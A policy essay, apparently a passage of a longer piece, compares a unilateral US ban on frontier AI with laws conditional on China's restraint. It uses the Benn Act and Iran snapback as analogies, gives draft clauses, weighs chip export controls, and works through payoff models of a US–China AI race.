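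China might not catch up so easily if its companies depend on American ones. *America First*, a Substack post, discusses whether the United States could slow AI alone, on the view that no other country can produce a frontier model. Anthropic says that Chinese companies have stayed close partly through distillation, or training their models on the outputs of stronger American ones. If American companies stopped releasing better models, Chinese companies would have nothing new to copy. They could still learn from existing models, though, so they might reach the American level before slowing down. China would then not get far ahead, but the United States would still lose its lead.

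A large lead can also make an agreement harder to reach. The forum post *alesziegler's quick takes* argues that China would probably accept a halt only if it set the same ceiling for both countries. The further ahead the United States is, the more it would give up by agreeing. The post tentatively suggests that this may be why Cold War nuclear arms treaties came only after the Soviet Union had more or less caught up.

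Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, likewise expect China to reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, though they want the United States to use the threat of "throttling" to get a mutual deal. American supporters of a slowdown may still want to keep first place. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that a coordinated slowdown could give developers time for safety work without sacrificing the American lead. If the United States insisted on keeping its lead and China insisted on equality, no deal would be acceptable to both.

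A ban could therefore make the United States more willing to accept an equal deal, because it would have less of a lead to give up. But the ban would also give China less reason to sign. McGuire's argument is stronger if China needs to be frightened into negotiating, and alesziegler's is stronger if China already wants a deal but will only accept equal terms.

### Britain's Benn Act

In 2019 the British Parliament took away Prime Minister Boris Johnson's option of leaving the European Union without an agreement, which he wanted to use as leverage. Johnson had taken office in July, promising that the United Kingdom would leave by 31 October, "do or die", with or without an agreement.

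Johnson wanted better terms than his predecessor, Theresa May, had negotiated. Lowy Institute's *Brexit* (2019) explains that he first demanded that the EU abandon the "backstop", a measure to prevent a hard border between Ireland and Northern Ireland that effectively required the UK to stay in a customs arrangement with the EU. He argued that he needed to be able to leave without a deal to get better terms, according to DW's *UK's Johnson warns MPs against blocking no-deal* (2019). In a statement on 2 September, published by Scoop, he warned that if MPs blocked his course they would "plainly chop the legs out from under the UK position" and make further negotiation impossible.

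A week later, Parliament passed the European Union (Withdrawal) (No. 2) Act 2019, known as the Benn Act after its sponsor, the Labour MP Hilary Benn. It required the prime minister to ask the EU by 19 October for an extension until 31 January 2020, unless the House of Commons had already approved a withdrawal agreement or an exit without one. The Act contained the text of the letter he had to send, and it required him to accept the extension if the EU agreed to the January date. He could withdraw the request if the Commons approved a deal or a no-deal exit by 30 October.

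Like a domestic ban, the Act removed something the other side feared before that side had given anything in return. If the talks failed, the EU would now probably face a delay instead of a disorderly exit, so it had less reason to concede. Johnson had more reason to concede, because failure would force him to break his main promise.

Johnson called the Benn Act the "Surrender Act". His office argued that without a hard deadline the EU no longer needed a deal, and could wait for a second referendum or for a government that wanted a softer Brexit. Reaction's *Benn Act could accidentally deliver Brexit victory for Boris* reports that two of the Act's supporters, Benn and his Labour colleague Emily Thornberry, assumed that Johnson's strategy had failed and that the majority against no deal could now secure a second referendum.

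Others doubted that Johnson's threat helped much. The Lowy Institute article calls it implausible that Britain gained real leverage by threatening something that would hurt Britain most. The Irish prime minister, Leo Varadkar, told Johnson in Dublin that there was "no such thing as a clean break", according to the Irish government's *Statement on the Visit of Prime Minister Boris Johnson Monday*. If leaving without a deal would only have led to more talks, the threat was weaker than Johnson claimed. But Varadkar, who was on the other side of the negotiation, had good reason to play down the threat.

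On 13 October, the journalist James Kirkup argued in *If Boris does a Brexit deal* that the Act mainly affected Johnson himself. Kirkup said Johnson could now leave the EU on time only with an agreement, so his position looked increasingly like "any deal is better than no exit".

By then Johnson had already changed his position. On 2 October he proposed a new plan for Northern Ireland, and the next day he told MPs that his proposals "do represent a compromise" (*Prime Minister Boris Johnson statement on Brexit negotiations*, 2019). Ireland and the rest of the EU objected that the plan still put trade barriers on the island. It also appeared to give the Democratic Unionist Party, Johnson's allies in Northern Ireland, a veto over whether it continued. On 10 October he met Varadkar and made concessions on customs and governance. Negotiators then finished an agreement in time for the European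 Council of 17–18 October.

The agreement put the customs barrier in the Irish Sea, between Northern Ireland and Great Britain, and the Democratic Unionists lost their veto. They called this a betrayal. Johnson could point out that the backstop was gone. He told the Commons that the new arrangements would end after four years unless a majority of the Northern Ireland Assembly chose to keep them (Parallel Parliament, *197 Boris Johnson debates involving the Cabinet Office*).

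On 19 October MPs voted 322 to 306 for an amendment that postponed their decision on the deal, as an LSE blog post describes. Johnson therefore had to ask for the extension. He sent the required letter unsigned, with a second letter explaining why he did not want a delay.

The October agreement disproves Johnson's prediction that the Act would make further negotiation impossible. The EU kept negotiating and replaced the backstop, even though some of his opponents had said it could not renegotiate anything. But the Act may still have weakened Britain's leverage, and Johnson might have won better terms without it. He made large concessions after it passed, and the Lowy Institute article notes that the EU stayed within limits it had set early in the talks.

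He might also have made the same concessions without the Act. Leaving without a deal looked less attractive the more his government prepared for it, with warnings of food and medicine shortages and badly disrupted trade. Nobody can separate the effect of these warnings from the effect of the Act.

The Act did not completely remove the threat either. Johnson's advisers gave newspapers many stories about ways around it, and the EU could not be sure they were bluffing. Thimont Jack pointed out in *Even a Commons majority for an EU withdrawal agreement* that MPs might also approve a deal and then fail to turn it into law before the deadline. The EU was therefore negotiating with a country that would probably not leave without a deal but still might.

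Parliament had also put off a no-deal exit by only three months, whereas Sanders and Casar want a permanent ban. And the EU still wanted an agreement, partly to settle arrangements for the Irish border. China would have a similar reason to keep negotiating after an American ban if it wanted chips or a guarantee against repeal. If it mainly wanted the United States to stop, the ban would already have achieved that.

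## The case for a law that depends on what the rival does

A domestic ban halts American AI development before China has done anything in return. A conditional law would either delay the halt until China matched it, or leave American development alone and penalize China for refusing a deal.

Most people who campaign for a pause in AI development already want a mutual one. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue by the blogger Scott Alexander, quotes the campaign group Pause AI, which asks for a treaty that China also signs. It also quotes the researcher David Krueger, who wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China, then everyone else. The dialogue's pro-pause character suggests that the two governments could prepare by setting a red line that would start the pause and green lines for ending it.

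Those terms are for an agreement, but Congress could write similar ones into American law before any agreement exists. The effect on China would depend heavily on the wording and on who decides whether China has met the condition.

### Three ways to write the condition

A trigger clause brings a restraint into force once the rival adopts a matching one. It might read:

> The prohibition in section 3 takes effect 30 days after the President certifies to Congress that China has adopted an equivalent prohibition and has admitted inspectors to its largest data centers. A Chinese law counts as adopted even if the only condition left for it to take effect is the entry into force of this Act.

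The second sentence prevents a deadlock. Without it, if China passed a mirror image of the American law, neither law could take effect until the other did. American states solved the same problem in their compact to elect the president by national popular vote. The compact takes effect in all member states at once, when states with a majority of electoral votes have joined.

The United States gives up nothing until the trigger operates. The clause is a promise in Schelling's sense, because it commits the country to a halt that China can obtain by halting too. Its weak point is the certificate, because a president who believes that America is winning the race could never sign one, and China would know this. Congress could reverse the default, so that the prohibition takes effect six months after China's unless the president certifies, with reasons, that China is not enforcing its own. Or it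 could leave the finding to a technical commission. But a decision-maker with very little discretion might have to accept a law that China does not enforce. McGuire thinks the Chinese government has little willingness to make robust commitments on AI safety or to keep them, and anyone who agrees with him will want the condition to require inspectors as well as a Chinese law.

A snapback clause applies once a deal is in force. It restores a penalty, or lifts a restraint, if the rival breaks its side:

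> If the Commission finds that China has materially breached the agreement, the export controls suspended under section 5 apply again after 30 days, unless Congress enacts a joint resolution to continue the suspension.

Under this wording, the commission decides, and Congress has to act to stop the penalty. If the controls returned only after a vote in Congress, China could hope for a long delay. A harsher version would lift the American prohibition itself, which is how Congress wrote its 1992 law on nuclear tests. China would then risk a renewed race rather than only the loss of chips.

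The last design is a penalty that tightens until the two sides reach a deal:

> From July 1, 2027, the total computing power of AI chips licensed for export to China in any quarter may not exceed 90 percent of the limit for the previous quarter. This section lapses when an agreement that meets the requirements of section 2 enters into force.

Under this wording the quarterly limit would fall to about 66% of its starting level after a year and 43% after two. The cuts would happen on schedule, so nobody would have to find a breach or be willing to punish one. The only decision left is whether an agreement meets the requirements, and Congress could give that decision to the president or keep it for itself. Schelling recommended dividing a large threat into small consecutive ones, so that the threatener can show by carrying out the first few that he will carry out the rest. But with small steps,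 China could put up with the early cuts while it built more chips of its own, and limits on new exports don't affect the chips it already has.

Some rules change as the rival changes but give it no reason to agree to anything. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes pegging the quality of the chips America exports to the performance of China's own, to keep a fixed American advantage in computing power. To be useful in bargaining, the rule would have to respond to what China does about AI rather than to what chips it can make.

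### Second place

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib, who expect China to refuse permanent second place, make the fullest argument for a conditional penalty. They published it in October 2026 under the subtitle *Trade Throttling for Pacing*, soon after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower AI development. They propose that the United States threaten to slow China's AI progress, most obviously by restricting its access to chips and rented computing power, and drop the threat if both sides agree to slow down.

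The threat is needed because pacing tends to preserve the countries' initial ranking. Suppose that China values first place at 10 and second place at 2, and that the lower risk of catastrophe under a deal is worth another 2 to it. A deal that keeps China second is then worth 4. If China thinks it has a 40% chance of overtaking the United States in a race, racing is worth 5.2 and it refuses the deal. If throttling cut that chance to 20%, racing would be worth 3.6 and China would accept. With these invented figures, China prefers the deal when it thinks its chance of overtaking is below 25%. Washington could also get China to accept by improving the deal. If the agreement let China draw level, and China valued equality at 6, the deal would be worth 8 and no threat would be necessary.

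Chinese reactions to the American debate fit the claim about second place. The state newspaper Global Times quoted experts who saw both the calls for a slowdown and the calls to press on as ways of containing China, and described Amodei's September letter as geared towards protecting the American lead (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), Beall recalls mentioning the nuclear cooperation between Washington and Moscow to a counterpart in Beijing, who replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union". One newspaper article and one remark are thin evidence of what Xi would sign, but they suggest that a Chinese official who proposed accepting a fixed American lead would face opposition at home.

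Goldstein and Salib had earlier relied on cooperation alone. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025) proposed that the two governments jointly back the world's best AI laboratory, which would have removed the question of who comes second. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) offers some theoretical support for that kind of inducement. It models a technology race in which the side that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can enforce itself because each side loses something by leaving it. When the rewards for coming first are high, however, the rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A president who wanted such a pact would have to offer it while the gap was within that range, and throttling would change the gap.

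Many Americans who support tighter chip controls want them whatever China does about AI safety. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis of American technology controls, sets out their reasoning: if AI that builds better AI is dangerous enough to justify speed limits at home, the United States can accept those limits only if it also slows China down. On that view, the controls have to continue during the slowdown. But the threat of tighter controls gives China no reason to sign an agreement if it expects to lose the chips either way, so the United States must also promise to stop if China signs. The tightening clause above does this by lapsing when an agreement enters into force, and without that provision it would be a plain export restriction.

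### Tying the president's hands on chips

China also has to expect the president to carry out the threat, and the events of 2025 gave it grounds for doubt. In August, the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of advanced AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, down from the 20% Trump first asked for (Bauerle Danzman, 2026, *A Strategy of Extraction*). By December it had approved sales of the H200, a more capable Nvidia chip. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) argued that the United States was "getting little in return" for chips that China did not want. According to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026), the administration also held back from answering Chinese cyberespionage with new export controls because it feared upsetting a trade truce. ChinaFile's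 *Chips and Soybeans* says the policy of pausing tariffs for 90 days was also losing its credibility as leverage.

This is close to Schelling's case of the executive that cannot hold a position because its negotiating partners know it is free to concede. His remedy was a law, and members of Congress have proposed several. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, introduced the SAFE Chips Act in December 2025. It would require the Commerce Department, for 30 months, to deny China any AI chip more advanced than those it could already buy. The AI Overwatch Act, from Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, would let Congress review and block chip sales much as it can block arms sales. His committee approved it in January 2026 by a large majority.

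In late 2026 the president still had most of his freedom over export controls. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were pressing Trump about the controls while he met Xi in September. On 23 November, in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) were still urging legislators to act, arguing that Washington could not claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes for China. Rhodium Group's December scenarios treat withdrawal of the H200 licences as still possible, so it seems no statute had taken the decision away from the president.

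The administration did tighten the controls, but it did so by its own rule. Days before Trump left for Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued a regulation that stopped Chinese AI developers from renting American computing power in overseas data centers. It also required licences for exports to five countries with a high risk of diversion, and restricted Chinese chip designers' access to foreign factories. Rhodium Group calls this the department's biggest move on technology controls in Trump's second term. The rule is evidence that the United States will sometimes use the penalty, even just before a summit. But it doesn't bind anybody, since the officials who wrote it can relax it after the next summit.

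A statute could bind the president, but the bills in the current Congress would do so in ways that have little to do with AI safety. The SAFE Chips Act would give him a firm reason to refuse China chips for 30 months, but it would also stop him from offering chips in exchange for inspections or a halt. Adding one sentence that allows exports under an agreement meeting stated requirements would turn the refusal into a bargaining position. The AI Overwatch Act is more flexible because Congress could allow a sale as part of a deal, but China would have to guess whether Congress would do so.

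Rhodium Group's scenarios also give an idea of how much the penalty could hurt. They compare the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms. Robust enforcement, including an end to the H200 licences, would double the American advantage in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. By 2030 the result depends largely on how many chips China can make for itself:

| American advantage in computing power, 2030 | China's chip output grows slowly | China's chip output grows fast |
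|---|---|---|
| Transactional approach, with Chinese access through American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Robust enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

Cutting off chips would be a severe penalty if Chinese production grows slowly, but would lose most of its effect by 2030 if production grows fast. Threatening a cutoff also encourages China to speed up production, so the United States has reason to use the penalty early. China can retaliate, for instance by withholding critical minerals, and Rhodium Group expects fear of retaliation to keep Washington from fully committing to either approach. A law that tightened automatically would prevent the president from hesitating, but it would also prevent him from stopping a trade war that had become too expensive.

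### Pauses that end if nobody follows

In the autumn of 2026, AI researchers and bloggers argued over whether companies should make their restraint conditional on what others do. Alexander started the dispute with a post called *Against SURA*, in which he rejected the view that people who fear AI should stop building it whatever anyone else does. He calls this view SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the full definition in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, and it covers countries as well as companies and their employees. Under SURA, a United States convinced of the danger should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if it expected China to keep racing.

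Alexander would prefer a mutual pause, but he doubts it will happen and wants to protect a fallback he calls Plan C. As Vitalik Buterin (2026) summarizes it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the companies that care most about safety widen their lead, then pause together when AI is about to become really dangerous. They use the time to make one system as safe as possible and release it just before less careful companies catch up. If the careful companies stopped today, they would have no lead to use later. According to Mowshowitz, Alexander also thinks stopping unilaterally lowers the chance of a mutual pause.

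Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replies that Plan C amounts in practice to the openly nationalist plan of winning the race, since everyone in a race believes they are the good side. His objection is moral, but it also applies to bargaining, because a rival still sees a state racing even if that state is doing so to have time for safety later.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander argued against a weak version of the case for unilateral pauses. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends limited or conditional pauses. A company would stop its frontier training runs, move the staff to products and alignment work (making AI systems do what their developers intend), and resume training if others did not pause in response. It would therefore risk only the progress it lost while waiting. Alexander was also open to a pause without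 a treaty. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he says that his second choice, after a mutual pause that includes governments, is a pause that the most safety-minded companies work out among themselves.

Irving also disputes the idea that a conditional pause is easier to obtain than an unconditional one. To pause unconditionally, a company only has to stop, but a conditional pause requires it to promise to act later on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors are doing and why. For example, a competitor that announced a pause but kept its data centers running at full power could say the data centers were serving customers. Irving says that companies tend not to act on such evidence.

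Anthropic has since unilaterally delayed pretraining its next model. Amodei wrote that the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly so the company could improve its security and alignment (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The delay shows how easily a company can stop when it sets the terms of the pause itself. But it is little evidence about Irving's mechanism, because Anthropic did not make it depend on what anyone else did. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay will push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

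The same group proposes something like Irving's pause for the United States. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It should resume only if the talks fail and the Chinese Communist Party seems determined to race whatever happens, and then as slowly as it can without losing.

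Irving's warning about evidence applies fully to this plan. Whether the Party "seems determined" is a judgement about intentions, and Americans who disagree about AI would disagree about that too. A statute would need an observable condition instead, such as China's failure to accept inspections by a fixed date. States can gather evidence more easily than companies, because they have intelligence agencies and can demand access as part of a deal, but they find it harder to change course. Anthropic's executives can restart a training run the next morning, whereas a government that had paused by law would need an official finding or a vote. If competitors refuse to pause, a company can do little except race, while the United States can also stop selling chips to China.

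### Would America really resume?

If legislators have called superintelligence deadly, their threat to resume racing is as hard to believe as a threat to repeal an unconditional ban. Suppose they write in a law that building superintelligence could kill everyone, but that the ban lapses if China does not adopt one too. If the ban lapsed and America resumed building, it would be adding to a danger that its own legislators had described in the law.

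The threat makes sense only for a government that thinks a race between two countries is less bad than a race that China runs alone. Some people hold that view because they think the first country to build superintelligence has a fair chance of surviving and would then dominate the other, or because they think American developers would be more careful than Chinese ones. Lifland's plan to resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China" is one example, since it treats both racing and losing as disasters. A Congress that wanted to make this threat would have to describe the danger as serious but survivable, and might then lose the votes of those who fear AI most.

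Automatic wording helps to some extent. When a ban lapses, nobody in government has to decide to race, because the companies are free to resume and at least some of them would. China would then only have to judge whether Congress would renew the ban. A new ban would have to get through both houses and past the president, so it might well fail even if many legislators regretted the lapse. But if China ignores an automatic threat, the threat will be carried out, which is the outcome Congress passed the law to prevent.

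A trade penalty avoids most of this difficulty. Refusing to sell chips costs American companies revenue and may provoke retaliation, but nobody thinks it would destroy the country. A government that thought building superintelligence was suicidal would have even more reason to keep chips from a rival that was building it. The threat is therefore consistent with the beliefs behind the law, and China has already seen the United States impose such controls. China would instead doubt the promise to lift the controls, but that problem is easier to solve because the two sides can exchange chips for inspections in instalments.

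Congress could also create the penalty by passing a tightening clause while American companies continued to work. This would keep the American programme available as a bargaining chip, but it would not make the United States safer in the meantime. Whether China would respond better to this than to an unconditional ban depends on what it wants from the race.

### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

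The best-known snapback clause was part of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions in Resolution 2231. Any participating state could notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance". The old sanctions would then return unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Russia or China could normally have vetoed new sanctions, but stopping the old ones from returning required a resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto.

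The snapback clause did not say clearly enough who could use it. Trump took the United States out of the agreement in 2018, and in 2020 his administration tried to invoke the clause, arguing that Resolution 2231 still listed the country as a participant. Most of the Council disagreed and took no action. The administration declared that the sanctions were back, but nearly every other government ignored the declaration, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in 2021.

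Britain, France and Germany invoked the clause on 28 August 2025. By then Iran had been exceeding the agreed limits for six years and had more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. The three governments offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran gave inspectors access, accounted for the uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four of the Council's fifteen votes. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also received four, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

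Procedurally, the snapback worked as its drafters intended, since Russia and China, both permanent members of the Security Council, opposed it and could not stop it. No one had to prove a breach before a neutral judge, but that made the result easier to contest. Iran argued that the United States had broken the agreement first and that the Europeans had not kept their own side of it. Russia and China called the European move legally void and refused to recognize the sanctions, so Iran kept two of its most important partners. Iran did not return to its earlier restraint after the sanctions were restored, and its foreign minister said that a recent arrangement with the UN's nuclear inspectors no longer applied.

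The long delay is more worrying for AI. The Europeans had known since 2019 that Iran was over the limits, but waited because invoking the clause would end what was left of the agreement. They acted when they did partly because their right to invoke it was due to expire on 18 October 2025. A country that starts eight months behind in AI could take the lead in less than six years. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on how to verify AI restraint, argues that reciprocal restraint answers the fear of losing to a foreign programme only if each country can act in time when the other secretly advances. Even the 30 days in the model clause above would be a noticeable part of an eight-month lead.

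An American statute would have some advantages over the UN clause. Washington does not need the Security Council's permission to restore its own export controls, though it would still need the Netherlands and Taiwan to enforce theirs. Congress could provide for small penalties that officials would be less reluctant to use than one that ends the whole agreement. It could also define a breach by something easy to observe:

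> Failure to admit inspectors to a declared data center within 14 days of a request is a material breach.

Under a rule that penalizes China for refusing an inspection, the commission would not have to prove what China was training. But the rule would also punish China if it refused for another reason, such as protecting military secrets. If the penalty were the loss of chips, some trade would be lost, but the United States could correct the mistake once inspectors were inside. Ending the American halt would be harder to undo, because the companies would have resumed work by the time anyone discovered the mistake, and China would have had good reason to do the same.

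## Whether the rival would stop or race on

The dispute over a domestic ban is mainly about how China would respond. People who want the United States to ban first hope that China would stop too, while those who want to keep the American programme as a bargaining chip expect China to race on.

### China's choice after a ban

Until one country commits itself, each must decide whether to race without knowing what the other will do. If the United States adopts a binding ban, China can see that choice before making its own, and the outcome depends on China's best reply. China no longer has to fear an American victory, so it only has to choose between racing alone and not racing at all.

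In a prisoner's dilemma, China would rather race alone, so the ban gives China its favourite outcome and the United States its least favourite. In a stag hunt, China would rather stop too, so both countries get their favourite outcome.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. This holds in a stag hunt, and an American ban would give China that confidence. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same confidence does harm because it makes China surer that it would win by racing on.

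Writers disagree about which game the United States and China are in. An article on the policy website China-US Focus describes US–China AI governance as a prisoner's dilemma and says that American policy has gone from braking to accelerating. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, think global AI competition looks more like a stag hunt. But the shared benefits they have in mind are fewer dangerous misunderstandings and more trade in AI, and two countries could get those while both kept building more powerful systems.

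Whether the rival would stop or race on may depend on how dangerous the technology is. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a one-round prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the two countries sabotage each other instead. Adding to the model an existential risk that builds up over time could make cooperation possible.

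### A model of the race

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a forum post by a philosophy teacher, works out how large the risk has to be. The post is about whether an agreement is feasible, not about bans, but its model also gives China's best response to a ban.

In the model, a country gets 1 if it wins the race and keeps control of its AI, and –1 if its rival does. With probability *q*, the winner loses control of its AI, which is a catastrophe for both countries. In one of the post's examples, somebody thinks a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, so it is worth –9. If neither country races, both get 0. If both race, each is equally likely to win.

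A country that races alone is certain to finish first, so it gets 1 with probability 1 – *q* and –9 with probability *q*. That comes to 1 – 10*q*. The other payoffs follow in the same way:

| What happens | Payoff to the country | *q* = 5% | *q* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | 1 – 10*q* | 0.50 | –1.0 |
| Both race | –9*q* | –0.45 | –1.8 |
| It stops and the other races | –1 – 8*q* | –1.40 | –2.6 |

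After an American ban, China gains from racing only if *q* is below 10%. At 5%, racing alone is worth 0.50 to China, so it races on. At 20%, racing alone is worth −1.0, so China stops even if nobody threatens to punish it. Similarly, a country that puts *q* above 10% gives up nothing of value by adopting a ban, since it would not want to race alone.

But if the United States races, China does better by racing too at any *q* below 100%. An American catastrophe would hurt China whether or not it raced, and racing gives it a chance of winning. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when *q* is below 10% and a stag hunt when *q* is above that.

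The 10% threshold comes from the assumed payoffs. In general, the threshold is the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the harm of a catastrophe. It is 50% if the value and the harm are equal, and 1% if the harm is 99 times the value. The post was partly a reply to a commentator, Hunter Ash, who had argued that stopping makes no sense unless the risk is "well north of 50%". Ash is right only if the harm of a catastrophe is no greater than the value of winning.

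A reader's comment on the post points out that the people in charge may value winning more than their country does. A leader might believe that fast progress will decide whether they die of old age or live more or less forever. If Chinese leaders valued winning at 3 and a catastrophe were still valued at –9, they would race alone at any *q* below 25%.

A country that races alone cannot lose to anybody, so the threshold does not depend on how bad losing would be or on the odds in a race between two countries. If China is racing out of fear of losing, a ban removes that fear, but what China does next depends on how much it wants to win and how dangerous it thinks winning is.

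Expert opinion is split close to the threshold. According to survey figures in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, between 38% and 51% of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale. If Chinese leaders consulted a random sample of these researchers, they might hear that the risk is above the threshold or that it is below.

The United States could also change China's reply by penalizing racing. At *q* = 5%, for example, losing access to American chips would make China stop only if the loss outweighed the 0.50 it gains by racing alone.

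Martin and Kelly claim that mutual restraint is rational for each state. In this model that is true in one sense at any level of risk, because both countries prefer neither racing to both racing. But restraint is China's best reply to an American halt only when *q* is above 10%. In the second half of their argument, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly say that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Such constraints might be enough in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma each country would still want to cheat, so an agreement would also need penalties.

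### How likely China has to be to follow

Suppose American legislators put *q* at 20%. If they knew that Chinese leaders shared this estimate and would stop because of it, a ban would be an easy decision, because both countries would get 0. But China's reply depends on its own estimate, which might be 5%.

The United States gets –1.8 if Congress does nothing and both countries race, and –2.6 if Congress passes a ban and China races on. Compared with doing nothing, the ban gains 1.8 if China follows and loses 0.8 if it doesn't, so it raises the expected US payoff if the probability that China follows is above about 31%.

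The comparison changes if Congress can pass a conditional law. Assume that passing the law does not itself lower the United States' payoff, and that the United States keeps racing unless China agrees to stop. If China refuses, the United States gets –1.8, just as it would without the law. With a 30% chance of success, the law's expected payoff is 0.7 × –1.8, or –1.26. A ban does better only if its chance of success is above about 52%.

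Both thresholds depend on the legislators' own estimate of *q*:

| American estimate of *q* | Chance of China following that a ban needs to beat doing nothing | Chance it needs to beat a conditional law that works 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68% | 78% |
| 10% | 50% | 65% |
| 20% | 31% | 52% |
| 30% | 21% | 44% |
| 50% | 10% | 37% |

People who think AI is very dangerous can therefore reasonably support a ban even if they doubt that China will follow, because they expect the race to end badly anyway. Somebody who puts the risk at 5% would need to be fairly confident that China would follow, so two legislators who agree about China's intentions could still vote differently if they disagree about the risk.

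The assumption that a conditional law has only a 30% chance of success may be too pessimistic. Within the model, such a law should succeed at least as often as a ban, because China cannot get the American halt without stopping too. Under the conditional law, China chooses between neither country racing, which is worth 0, and both racing, which is worth –9*q*. It should therefore agree to stop at any *q* above zero, even in a prisoner's dilemma, whereas after a ban it stops only if *q* is above 10%.

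A ban can be better than the conditional law only for reasons left out of the model. China might doubt that an American president would ever certify its compliance, or suspect that the conditions were written to keep it in second place. A ban avoids these doubts because it has no conditions. But to justify the ban at *q* = 20%, the doubts would have to put the conditional law's chance of success more than 20 percentage points below the ban's.

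### If racing together is more dangerous

The calculations so far assume that *q* is the same whether one country races or two. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons to think that a contest raises *q*. Rivals have less time to work on controlling AI and spend less on safety research. They also become more secretive, which makes it harder for outsiders to notice problems, and developers may loosen restraints to save time.

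Suppose that *q* is 20% when one country races alone. If the United States stops and China continues, the United States still gets –2.6. If both race and *q* rises to 29%, the United States gets 9 × –0.29 = –2.61, which is slightly worse. So if joint racing raises *q* to 29% or more, the United States does better to stop even if China never does. Tegmark calls this situation a suicide race. A ban would then be justified even if it had no value as a bargaining move.

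The same effect could encourage China to continue, though. If *q* is 20% when both countries race but only 8% when China races alone, the United States improves its payoff from –1.80 to –1.64 by stopping. China then gains 0.20 by racing on, because the American halt gives it time to be careful.

China might not use the extra time for safety. If it expected Congress to repeal the ban within a few years, it would have a reason to hurry. Chinese developers might also be less careful than American ones, and Rendall and colleagues warn that when several actors can each build a dangerous system, the least cautious may determine the outcome. If China racing alone carried a 30% risk, the risk from both countries racing would have to exceed 38% for stopping alone to be the better choice.

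Nobody has measured how much competition adds to the risk, and nine percentage points is not an absurd figure. But anyone who defends a ban on this ground has to believe that a lone Chinese project would be safer than a race between two countries, and few American supporters of the ban say so.

### When one country is ahead

The even odds in the model don't match most estimates of the American lead. If the United States would win 70% of the time, a race between two countries is worth –1.48 to it at *q* = 20%, instead of –1.8. Stopping alone is still worth –2.6. A ban is then better than racing only if the probability that China follows is above 43%, because the leader gives up more by leaving the race. If *q* were below about 4%, a United States with these odds would rather race than have both countries stop.

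*DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) uses a ten-mile footrace to illustrate how a lead affects the decision to race. The winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, while the opponent starts at the beginning, should probably run. Two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race, since each has a good chance of being shot.

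The example of the two runners supports an agreement, but it also shows the risk of stopping first. If one runner sits down, the other is no longer in danger and can walk to the finish. The second runner would have a reason to stop only if finishing were dangerous, for example because the winner could lose control of the AI.

Roussel and colleagues model a leader and a laggard more fully. In their model, a country that races moves faster than one that pauses, but accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. Pausing avoids that risk. Depending on how bad a catastrophe would be and how far ahead the leader is, both countries may pause, both may race, or they may be in a stag hunt. In another case, which they call "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

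Their formulas show how Subversion can arise. Suppose the winner takes everything, the stronger country usually wins, and the United States would win 90% of the time if both countries made the same choice. The United States should then pause, whatever China does, if a catastrophe is at least about as bad as a safe victory is good. China should keep racing against a paused United States unless a catastrophe is at least 3.7 times that bad. Between those thresholds, the United States should pause and China should keep racing, even though they agree about the danger.

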